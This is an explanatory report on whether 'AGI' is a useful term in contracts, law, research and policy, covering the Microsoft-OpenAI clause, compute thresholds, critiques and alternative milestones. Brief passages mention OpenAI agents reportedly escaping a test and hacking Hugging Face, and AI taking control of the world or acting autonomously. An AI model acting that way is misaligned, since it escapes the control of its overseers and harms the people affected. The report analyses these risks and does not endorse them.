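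The panel addressed Microsoft's fear that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, but not the risk of a late declaration, because its job was to verify declarations that only OpenAI could make. OpenAI also had the most to gain from a declaration, since it would then stop sharing revenue. At its August 2026 revenue, each 10% it shared would have cost it more than $4 billion a year.

A panel can make a vague trigger workable, because a majority vote always produces an answer, but it can't make that answer predictable. The announcement did not say who would sit on the panel, how the companies would choose them or what evidence would count. Panelists who think like Agüera y Arcas would have verified AGI at once, while panelists who think like Marcus might have refused for a decade. Vague terms are common in contracts. Mergers, for example, can depend on whether a "material adverse change" has occurred,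 but judges have decided many disputes over that phrase, so lawyers have some idea how the next one will end. AGI would arrive only once, so there could be no earlier cases to learn from.

Neither chief executive seemed to believe in the milestone their companies had put into the contract. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and that Nadella had dismissed claims of reaching it as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March 2025, OpenAI had written that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A company with that view can still sign a contract that depends on a single date, but it is agreeing to pick a point that it thinks has no special importance.

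On 27 February 2026, after OpenAI announced new investors and partners, including Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their agreement had not changed. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it "remains the same", but did not give the definition. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that replaced both with dates. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will share revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) and Willison both took the phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman said much the same in September.

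The companies said they wanted certainty and greater predictability, which fits the view that nobody could measure whether the old trigger had been met. They had other reasons too. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and according to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business. The April terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. The AGI clause was one part of a larger bargain, so removing it is only moderate evidence that it had become unworkable.

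When the companies replaced the AGI trigger with dates that anyone can check, they also gave up the clause's original purpose. In 2019, OpenAI wanted to keep its most powerful technology out of an ordinary commercial licence. A date can't do that, because nobody knows what OpenAI will have built by then. If it builds something in 2029 that everyone accepts as AGI, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about three years.

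OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 included another trigger that anyone can check without a panel of experts. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. This trigger suits an agreement about ownership, though a high share price doesn't show that AI has benefited humanity, which is the Foundation's mission.

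### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The promise in OpenAI's charter is harder to replace with a date, because it concerns what a rival has built. OpenAI would have to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that companies racing towards AGI would not have time to make it safe. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the promise as one way its structure gave it the right incentives.

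Whether anyone is within two years of AGI depends on the definition, even when the forecasts come from the same site. Metaculus's latest forecast for "weakly general" AI, September 2027, would satisfy the charter's two-year condition, but its forecast for "general" AI, November 2030, would not. Both forecasts also cover all developers worldwide, whereas the charter requires a forecast for a particular project.

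This makes the condition hardest to meet in a close race, because it applies only when one rival is clearly ahead. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within two years, and OpenAI and three rivals are equally likely to build it first. Each rival then has a 25 per cent chance of winning, so none has a better-than-even chance and OpenAI can go on competing. If "success" instead means building AGI, whether first or not, several rivals could qualify at once, and the charter doesn't specify which of them OpenAI should help.

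Before helping, OpenAI would also have to judge that the rival was safety-conscious and shared its values, and OpenAI's own business would be at stake in that decision. The charter gives the rival no right to demand help and names no outsider to check the decision. Microsoft at least had a contract and could have gone to court over a false declaration.

Competition law might prevent OpenAI from keeping the promise. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. A company may stop making a product on its own, but OpenAI planned to work out the details with the rival in "case-by-case agreements". Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI down. Their complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had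 written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers may well lose, but a company's lawyers would consider this case before approving an agreement to stop competing.

OpenAI's charter was still on its website in August 2026, but Altman left its promise out of the principles he published in April. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing, and it depends on there being a safety problem, not on a forecast of AGI. In September, Altman said that the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety risks, and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

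OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards but praises competition because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". That is a reasonable objection to the charter's promise, because if the leading companies stopped competing and joined the one in front, a single organisation would control the most capable AI. A shared standard can slow every company down without favouring one, and nobody has to estimate which one is two years from AGI.

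### A committee that has to study AGI

The US Congress has used the term for a much more modest purpose, to describe part of a committee's work. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, a yearly law that sets policy for the Department of Defense, required the department to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must form a policy for adopting and controlling AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also study the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess how far rival countries have progressed towards it, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

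No company gains or loses a right under this section when AGI arrives. Because the committee has to study systems that approach AGI, it can do its work without deciding exactly where AGI begins. If its members interpret the term too broadly, they will waste some time on systems that turn out not to matter. They can correct this at their next meeting, or cover several definitions in the same report. OpenAI's board, by contrast, could not have told Microsoft that its licence had ended under some definitions but not others.

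The term could still cause some confusion. One official might plan for an AI that can do office work while another plans for one that can run a military campaign, and a reader of their joint report might not notice. The committee can largely avoid this by stating which abilities it means. A later law might also borrow the term from this one and attach real duties to it. Congress would then need a definition that people could apply in a dispute.

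### Laws that count computing power

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties on the companies that build the most advanced AI. To determine when those duties apply, both laws rely on the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, rather than on whether the model is AGI.

| Rule | Computing power used in training | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations, as a guide | Document the model, summarise its training data and follow copyright law |
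| EU, general-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft |
| California, frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on the model before release and report critical safety incidents |
| California, large frontier developer | The same, plus annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

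The EU's law defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of different tasks. The definition doesn't compare models with humans, so nobody has to decide which humans to use or whether a model must match them at most tasks or all of them. Stricter duties apply, in principle, to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

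A developer can estimate this number before training begins. For a typical language model it is about:

6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. Outsiders can roughly check the amount of computation from the hardware used. A modern AI chip running at about 40 per cent of its top speed performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 such chips would reach the EU's threshold in 29 days and California's in about 290. The EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. A comparable rule for AGI wouldn't work, because a company can't know in advance whether an expert panel will agree that it has built AGI.

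But computing power is a poor guide to danger. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, using 37 billion parameters for each. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and 3 per cent of California's. The following month, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. A company that looked only at the thresholds would have put R1 in a lower risk class than older, clearly weaker models.

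This problem grows as training methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2027. A fixed threshold would then exclude models as capable as those it was designed to cover. More ordinary models would also cross it as chips became cheaper, unless regulators raised the threshold.

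Training also determines only part of what a system can do. OpenAI's memory features greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 without more training. A small model built for biology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to account for this. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences.

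Lawmakers knew about these weaknesses and left room to correct them. The European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold after considering evidence such as its test results and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The law's revenue test spares small companies the most expensive duties, but it also gives a small company with a very dangerous model fewer obligations than a large company with a safer one.

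An imperfect trigger is easier to accept when crossing it has limited consequences. If a harmless model passes 10²⁶ operations, its developer has to write an unnecessary report. The same threshold would be much harder to defend if it required the developer to hand over the model or close down. Under the OpenAI clause, Microsoft could have lost the technology it had invested more than $13 billion to obtain because of a mistaken declaration of AGI.

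The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations to put them through a government testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill also refers to "artificial superintelligence", which it defines partly by the ability to match or exceed humans at most cognitive tasks, much as others define AGI. It would place no obligations on developers for building a system that met this definition, but the Department of Energy would have to study how likely such AI was and give Congress options for controlling it, including nationalisation.

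## Does aiming at AGI improve or distort priorities?

A goal does not need the exact definition that a law or contract needs, provided it leads people to choose good projects. Critics say aiming at AGI leads researchers and governments to choose bad ones. Defenders reply that the term let people prepare for very capable AI years before anyone could build it.

### Six traps for researchers

The most detailed criticism is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. A north-star goal is a single aim that steers a whole field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

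| Trap | What goes wrong | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and assume they share a goal | Evidence: conflicting published definitions |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to experiments that could never prove the researchers wrong | Evidence of weak methods across AI research |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about what society should want as a technical matter | Principle |
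| Goal lottery | Money, luck or the available hardware decides which goal wins | Historical cases |
| Generality debt | Researchers count on a future general tool and put off deciding what it is for | Mostly principle |
| Normalized exclusion | People affected by AI, and experts in other fields, have no say in its goals | Evidence of harm from exclusion in many kinds of AI |

The illusion of consensus has the best evidence. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the 16 authors, gives a political example in a separate article, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025). When the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, they described AGI in five or six different ways. They started with AI that does anything a person could do behind a computer, but better, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio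 points out that this last description could include a calculator.

The bad science trap often begins with a word borrowed from psychology. One group of researchers built a model that could link an object to its wider visual setting, and called this ability evidence of "imagination". Because they didn't define imagination, no result could have shown that the model lacked it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think that researchers confuse searching data for patterns with testing a prediction they made beforehand. If the prediction is only that a system will be a step towards AGI, almost any improvement confirms it.

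The goal lottery has shaped AI research before. For decades most of the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. Deep learning revived partly because suitable hardware became widely available. Researchers now compete for top scores on popular tests, and those scores bring money and prestige whether or not they predict usefulness. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect that Chollet's ARC puzzles, though designed to encourage new approaches, have become another such contest.

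The claim that researchers wrongly presume value-neutrality is mainly conceptual, and no experiment could settle it. The argument is that "intelligence", like "health", contains a judgement about which abilities are worth having, so a purely mathematical definition hides that judgement without removing it. Generality debt is also mainly a conceptual point. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including a large number of tasks, many kinds of data, and success on material the system did not see in training. A laboratory that promises generality without choosing among these meanings has put off deciding what it is promising. Salvaggio gives the more worrying example of people who defend AI's growing energy use by saying that AGI will work out how to stop climate change.

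Much of the paper's evidence shows that AI research has problems, but not that aiming at AGI makes them worse. The evidence about exclusion includes image software that labelled Black people as gorillas, a fault that companies had still not properly fixed more than eight years later. This is a good reason to involve more people in designing AI, but the software was narrow and had little to do with AGI. The cases of weak methods have the same limitation. Someone could check whether papers that aim at AGI define their terms less often, or replicate less well, than similar papers with narrower aims, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make no such comparison.

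### Would a better definition be enough?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing them. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among lines of research. It could also mean consulting trade unions, which Salvaggio says have had little part in discussions of AGI even though it is supposed to transform work.

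They also consider whether researchers should keep AGI as a goal but define it better. They accept that Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI largely avoid the illusion of consensus and could help society set standards for specific risks. But they give three reasons for dropping the goal. First, people usually want AGI to unify the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, people attach so many hopes and fears to the word that a careful definition can't control how they use it. Third, if the field needs one overall aim, they think it should be to support and benefit human beings.

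The second reason is the strongest. OpenAI had had a published definition of AGI for eight years when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and he didn't mention it. The first reason counts against making AGI the only goal, but a company can pursue AGI and specific goals together. DeepMind, for example, was founded to build AGI, and its AlphaFold system solved the well-defined biology problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for that work in 2024.

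The proposed replacement is at least as vague as AGI. Nearly every company believes that its products benefit people, and it would be harder to agree on what benefits people than on what counts as cognitive work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would leave that question to democratic deliberation, which might produce a more legitimate goal but probably not a more specific one.

They also allow an exception that could help the other side. They write that strong agreement on a single goal may be crucial when people have to act together against something like the climate crisis. Anyone who expects AI to threaten the whole world can claim the same exception. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous very capable AI would be and how near it is, which an argument about good research practice can't settle.

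Aiming at AGI has a mixed record in research. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the goal when many researchers considered it eccentric, and OpenAI's bet on one large model for many tasks replaced a great deal of work on separate programs for summarizing, answering questions and writing code. That success supports aiming at AGI, but it also supports pluralism, because most researchers were taking other approaches in 2018. But the transformer, the design behind those models, came from Google researchers trying to improve machine translation. If everyone in the field had aimed directly at AGI, they might not have found it.

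### Three complaints about policy

Critics of AGI in policy make several claims that need different evidence. One is that racing to AGI leads a country to neglect the AI it already has. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued this in the New York Times in August 2025. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* sums up their message as "we should stop obsessing over AGI". Schmidt and Xu feared that Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI was alienating the public and letting China get ahead in using existing AI. A month later, according to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), two analysts argued in Foreign Policy that China was concentrating on steady improvement and widespread adoption, especially in robotics.

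If AI takes decades to spread through an economy, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, adoption will matter more than who builds the best model first. But research and adoption can support each other. The American companies that say they are building AGI have also increased their sales several times over in a year, and they need those sales to pay for research. Better evidence for the complaint would show that American firms and public services adopt AI more slowly than Chinese ones, and that attention to AGI is the reason. By December 2025, Schmidt was arguing in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* that the United States had to compete on all fronts.

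A second complaint is that belief in imminent AGI has misled governments. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 that the idea had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. Narayanan and Kapoor warned their readers that one disappointing product is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and it looks weaker after the following year's progress. AGI, strictly defined, may still be far away, but a government that had stopped preparing in August 2025 would have been surprised by how much AI research Claude was leading a year later.

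Salvaggio has firmer evidence from a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the article's title is about timing, and a researcher who believes that AGI needs a new idea could still expect somebody to have it soon. Even a late median forecast wouldn't make preparation foolish. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and governments routinely prepare for less likely disasters.

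Another result from the same survey supports Salvaggio better. 77 per cent of respondents preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Officials who assume that AI researchers as a group want a race to AGI are mistaken.

Belief in a race to AGI has affected policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the Biden administration came to see the United States and China as racing to AGI, and tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Those who seem to have shaped that thinking include Schmidt and several research organisations, such as RAND. It is harder to say whether the belief misled the administration, because advanced chips also have military uses that could justify restrictions without reference to AGI.

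The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the third complaint, that the word helps companies raise money and avoid accountability. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They argue that the promise of AGI makes a program that predicts words seem able to run social services or do science by itself, and gives people a reason to neglect present problems. Schmidt, for example, had said that nobody should worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Bender and Hanna also say that such promises helped motivate the Stargate data centre project and a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025.

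AI companies do have a financial incentive to promote AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* suggests that their valuations may depend partly on their promises of AGI, which gives them a strong reason to declare success eventually. But a company can profit from a true prediction, so the incentive doesn't show that the prediction is false. AGI's influence on legislation is less certain, because Hanna and Bender do not show that supporters of the proposed ban on state AI regulation were thinking of AGI rather than, say, the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

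People who expect AGI also disagree about what governments should do. Some want fewer rules so that the United States can win the race to build it, while others, including the Future of Life Institute, want far stricter rules. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable and gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". This may be true of the first group, but the second demands that governments act because it expects AGI.

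### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report.

It described AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only equalled people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which describes what many researchers call superintelligence. Anyone running the programme would need to know which of the two Congress was funding.

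The commission proposed that Congress let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that decides which government orders suppliers must fill first. Neither measure requires mentioning AGI. Reuters reporter Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies, and The Obsolete Newsletter called its evidence for the race "threadbare".

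Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). He argued that the United States should expect to be surprised by how advanced China was, and shouldn't wait for its spies to report that China had gone ahead. He said it should therefore act decisively and start a "strategic North Star project". This is a reasonable argument for insurance. If being second would be disastrous, a country can justify spending heavily even when it doubts that its rival is racing.

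Kuiken was less convincing when Axios asked what would happen if nobody could control AGI. He said he would rather the US government had it than China's, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. He gave a reason for the US to own a controllable AGI, but didn't address what would happen if it couldn't be controlled. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said complacency would worry him more than a lack of regulation.

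Narayanan and Kapoor object that a race to AGI has no finish line, since they expect neither a clear moment of arrival nor an immediate advantage for the winner. The commission's proposal, for example, included no test of success, so Congress would have had trouble judging whether the programme was on schedule, and nobody could have said when to end it. Asia Times similarly argues that American strategy as a whole is built around a concept that the country can neither define nor measure.

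Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, object for nearly the opposite reason. In their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, reported by Fortune (2025), they warn that a Manhattan Project-style push could provoke an attack. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop it. They could hack the computers training the system or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. A huge government programme that announced its aim of winning would be an obvious target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Instead of a race, they recommend deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

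The two objections rest on opposite beliefs about whether being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage. If it doesn't, a well-informed rival has little reason to risk war to prevent it. If rivals are right to consider sabotage, being first must bring something close to a lasting advantage. A policymaker can't accept both objections as descriptions of the same future, but it is somewhat reassuring that people with such different expectations advise against the same programme.

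The danger of sabotage also depends on what rivals believe. China might attack because American officials kept saying that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, even if Narayanan and Kapoor turned out to be right. A vague milestone adds to that risk because deterrence works best when each side knows what would provoke the other, and two governments with different ideas of AGI could easily misjudge how close the race was.

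Schmidt's own positions show how unsettled this debate is. He chairs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank whose January 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on efforts such as the Manhattan Project. Two months later he co-wrote the warning against a Manhattan Project, and by August he wanted Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over AGI. He may have changed his mind, or he may not have agreed with the memo. He could also support public funding for AI research while opposing a declared race to superintelligence, two policies that the term "AGI" makes easy to confuse.

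### Planning for AI that does not exist yet

The best defence of AGI as a goal for policy is that officials need some way to discuss AI that nobody has built. Listeners who hear only "AI" think of the products they already use. "Advanced AI" is a little better, but its meaning changes with each new model. "AGI" roughly describes a level of ability, which prompts people to ask what would happen if AI reached it.

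Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races used the term "AGI" a quarter of a century before such AI looked close. Its conclusions didn't depend on an exact threshold for what counts as AGI. Congress used the term in much the same way when it created the Defense Department's committee on future AI.

Three documents from around 2025 show what such planning looks like. METR's short briefing, *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and perform at an expert level, even on complicated projects that last months. It makes no recommendations, but describes possible benefits in medicine, education and science, and four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control.

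Much of the briefing does not depend on the term. METR notes that weaker systems could cause all four dangers to a lesser degree. Its evidence on weapons came from OpenAI's 2024 model o1. Experts had rated o1's plans for biological threats above those of human specialists 72 per cent of the time. A government worried by that figure should look at laboratory suppliers and at the particular model, whether or not it is called AGI. The term is more useful in the discussion of employment, where METR asks whether demand for human labour can last when AGI "workers" are abundant. That question makes sense only for AI that can do most kinds of work.

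Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, took a wider view in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They argue that nobody can be sure when or whether AGI will come, but that its arrival is plausible enough for the government to take seriously. The five problems are:

- sudden military advantage from a "wonder weapon"
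- slower shifts in the balance of power between countries
- amateurs who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction
- artificial agents that act on their own
- instability as countries race for AGI or fear that a rival will reach it

Mitre and Predd, who do not recommend any one strategy, want officials to test every proposal against all five problems, because solving one can make another worse. For instance, a Manhattan Project might secure the wonder weapon but increase the risk of war, while sharing AI freely might spread its economic benefits but also help an amateur make a pathogen. The broad term "AGI" is useful here because officials need to consider the problems together. An official who planned only for biological weapons and another who planned only for the balance of power could each choose a sensible policy that undermined the other's. However, a heading such as "very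 capable AI" could serve the same purpose.

In a May 2025 report for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, a panel led by the futurist Jerome Glenn went further and urged the assembly to hold a special session on AGI. The panel, which included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also proposed a global observatory to track progress and give early warning, an international system for certifying that AGI is safe, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency.

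The term "AGI" is most useful for getting a problem onto the agenda and becomes less useful as governments get closer to binding rules. Of these proposals, a special session needs only a topic that diplomats recognize, and "AGI" is probably better for that than a list of test scores. An observatory has to decide what to measure, and could report on several abilities without declaring that AGI had arrived. Certification would need tests for particular dangers. A convention that restricted AGI would need a legal definition, and would face the same trouble that Microsoft and OpenAI had in applying theirs.

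Even so, it is hard to credit the term "AGI" with the preparation that has taken place. Other writers drew attention to the same future by discussing superintelligence or transformative AI. Governments might have noticed very capable AI through either of those terms, or after ChatGPT's release.

### How the public reacts to the words

A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) says there is no such thing as AGI, but concedes that the word makes people "sit up and listen". No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by asking comparable groups the same questions about "AGI", "advanced AI" and "superintelligence", with only the label changed.

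Experiments on more ordinary terms than "AGI" suggest that labels can affect how people respond to AI. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues described the same decision-making systems to people under different names (*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, 2021). In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 552 participants that focused on anxiety, found that the choice of term also affected people's reactions to AI.

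Polls about more capable AI used different questions, so they allow only rough comparisons.

| Poll of US adults | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Expert-level AI" | 57% against developing it, at least until proven safe |
| The same | "Superhuman AI" | 64% against developing it, at least until proven safe |
| Anthis and Pauketat, 2023 | "Smarter-than-human AI" | 63% for a ban |
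| Poll reported by PC Gamer | "Superintelligence" | 63% for regulation to prevent it, 16% against |

The first two results come from one survey of 2,000 people, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents read a short description of each kind of AI, so they were reacting to a difference in ability as well as in name (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). The institute campaigns for strict regulation, but the other polls found similar opposition. Anthis and Pauketat (2024) asked about a ban, and the poll in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* asked about prevention. Opposition stayed between 63 and 64 per cent across three names for AI beyond human ability, so the exact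 name may matter little once people understand that the AI would surpass them.

*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports when American adults expected three kinds of AI to arrive, without being given definitions. Excluding answers of "never", the median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. Specialists often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" as synonyms, but the public apparently took AGI to be something less impressive. An official who warns voters that AGI is near may therefore alarm them less than intended.

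Politicians can also get whatever answer they prefer from survey questions that describe a choice between policies. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80 per cent of US adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent put speed first. Schmidt's think tank partnered on that survey. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* suggests that the public also wants to win the race with China. Many people probably hold both views, and neither survey asked them to choose between safety and leadership.

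Campaigners who want attention may do better with specific harms than with any name for future AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026, in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial as they listened to messages about AI. It reports that one story worked with men and women on both sides. The story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described how OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, before turning to future catastrophes.

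## Which terms and measures could replace AGI?

Officials, forecasters and campaigners can replace "AGI" with something more specific. Toner, who wants to retire the term, thinks people use it mainly for two kinds of prediction. Some expect a sudden change in how the world works, and she advises them to name the milestone that would cause it. Others only mean that AI still has a long way to go, and they could say that or use the word "superintelligence".

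### Seven alternatives

The table judges seven alternatives by the same four tests as AGI: shared meaning, observable arrival, important change and better decisions.

| Alternative | Do people mean the same thing? | Can anyone observe it? | What changes? | Which decisions could it help with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Only if they state how much of the work AI does | Partly, with access to company records | AI may improve much faster | Oversight of AI companies |
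| Self-sufficient AI | Mostly | Roughly | AI no longer needs people to survive | How far to automate chip-making and power |
| AI as adaptable as a human | Partly | Partly, through tests of learning | Displaced workers may have no new jobs to move to | Income support and training |
| "Powerful AI" | Fairly closely | Partly | Research may speed up greatly | Science and security planning |
| Superintelligence | Only roughly | Not near the threshold | People may lose control | Long-term safety and treaties |
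| Levels of AGI | Yes, within the scale | Only with agreed tests | Nothing specific at most levels | Comparing systems |
| Economic growth | Yes | Yes, after a delay | The economy expands faster | Taxes and public spending |

Automated AI research is important because AI that improves AI could speed up its own progress, but people use different thresholds for it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. This is roughly AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The choice is hypothetical, because a company can keep both. AI could meet this standard while people still contributed something useful, so the milestone may come before full automation.

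On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group thought this AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Even access to a company's records may not settle the matter, though. METR wrote that much of the evidence it had to withhold had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it.

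In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in January 2026. AI systems would reach it if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and build new data centres, using robots for the physical work. Cotra thought such AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find this forecast absurd. She considers that an advantage of the milestone, because it makes clear a disagreement that the term "AGI" can hide.

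AI could have all the necessary abilities and still not be self-sufficient if people kept running the power stations. Cotra wants the milestone to depend on such choices. She expects AI and chip companies to automate their own production within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about something important. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI could replace the last few human workers.

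AI self-sufficiency is directly relevant to human extinction, since AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would soon stop working too. But it would be a bad trigger for safety rules. Cotra points out that AI could take control of the world while it still needed people for physical tasks, so governments would have to act well before AI was self-sufficient.

Toner suggests the term "AI that is as adaptable as humans" for people who worry about permanent job losses. Workers who lose one task can't simply move to another if AI learns every new task as quickly as they do. An employer could test adaptability by giving an AI and a new recruit the same month of training in an unfamiliar job. The result might depend on the job, because an AI that learned bookkeeping in a day could fail to learn warehouse work at all.

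Dario Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and has preferred "powerful AI" since 2024. He summarises powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body but can control laboratory equipment and robots. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working ten to 100 times as fast as a person.

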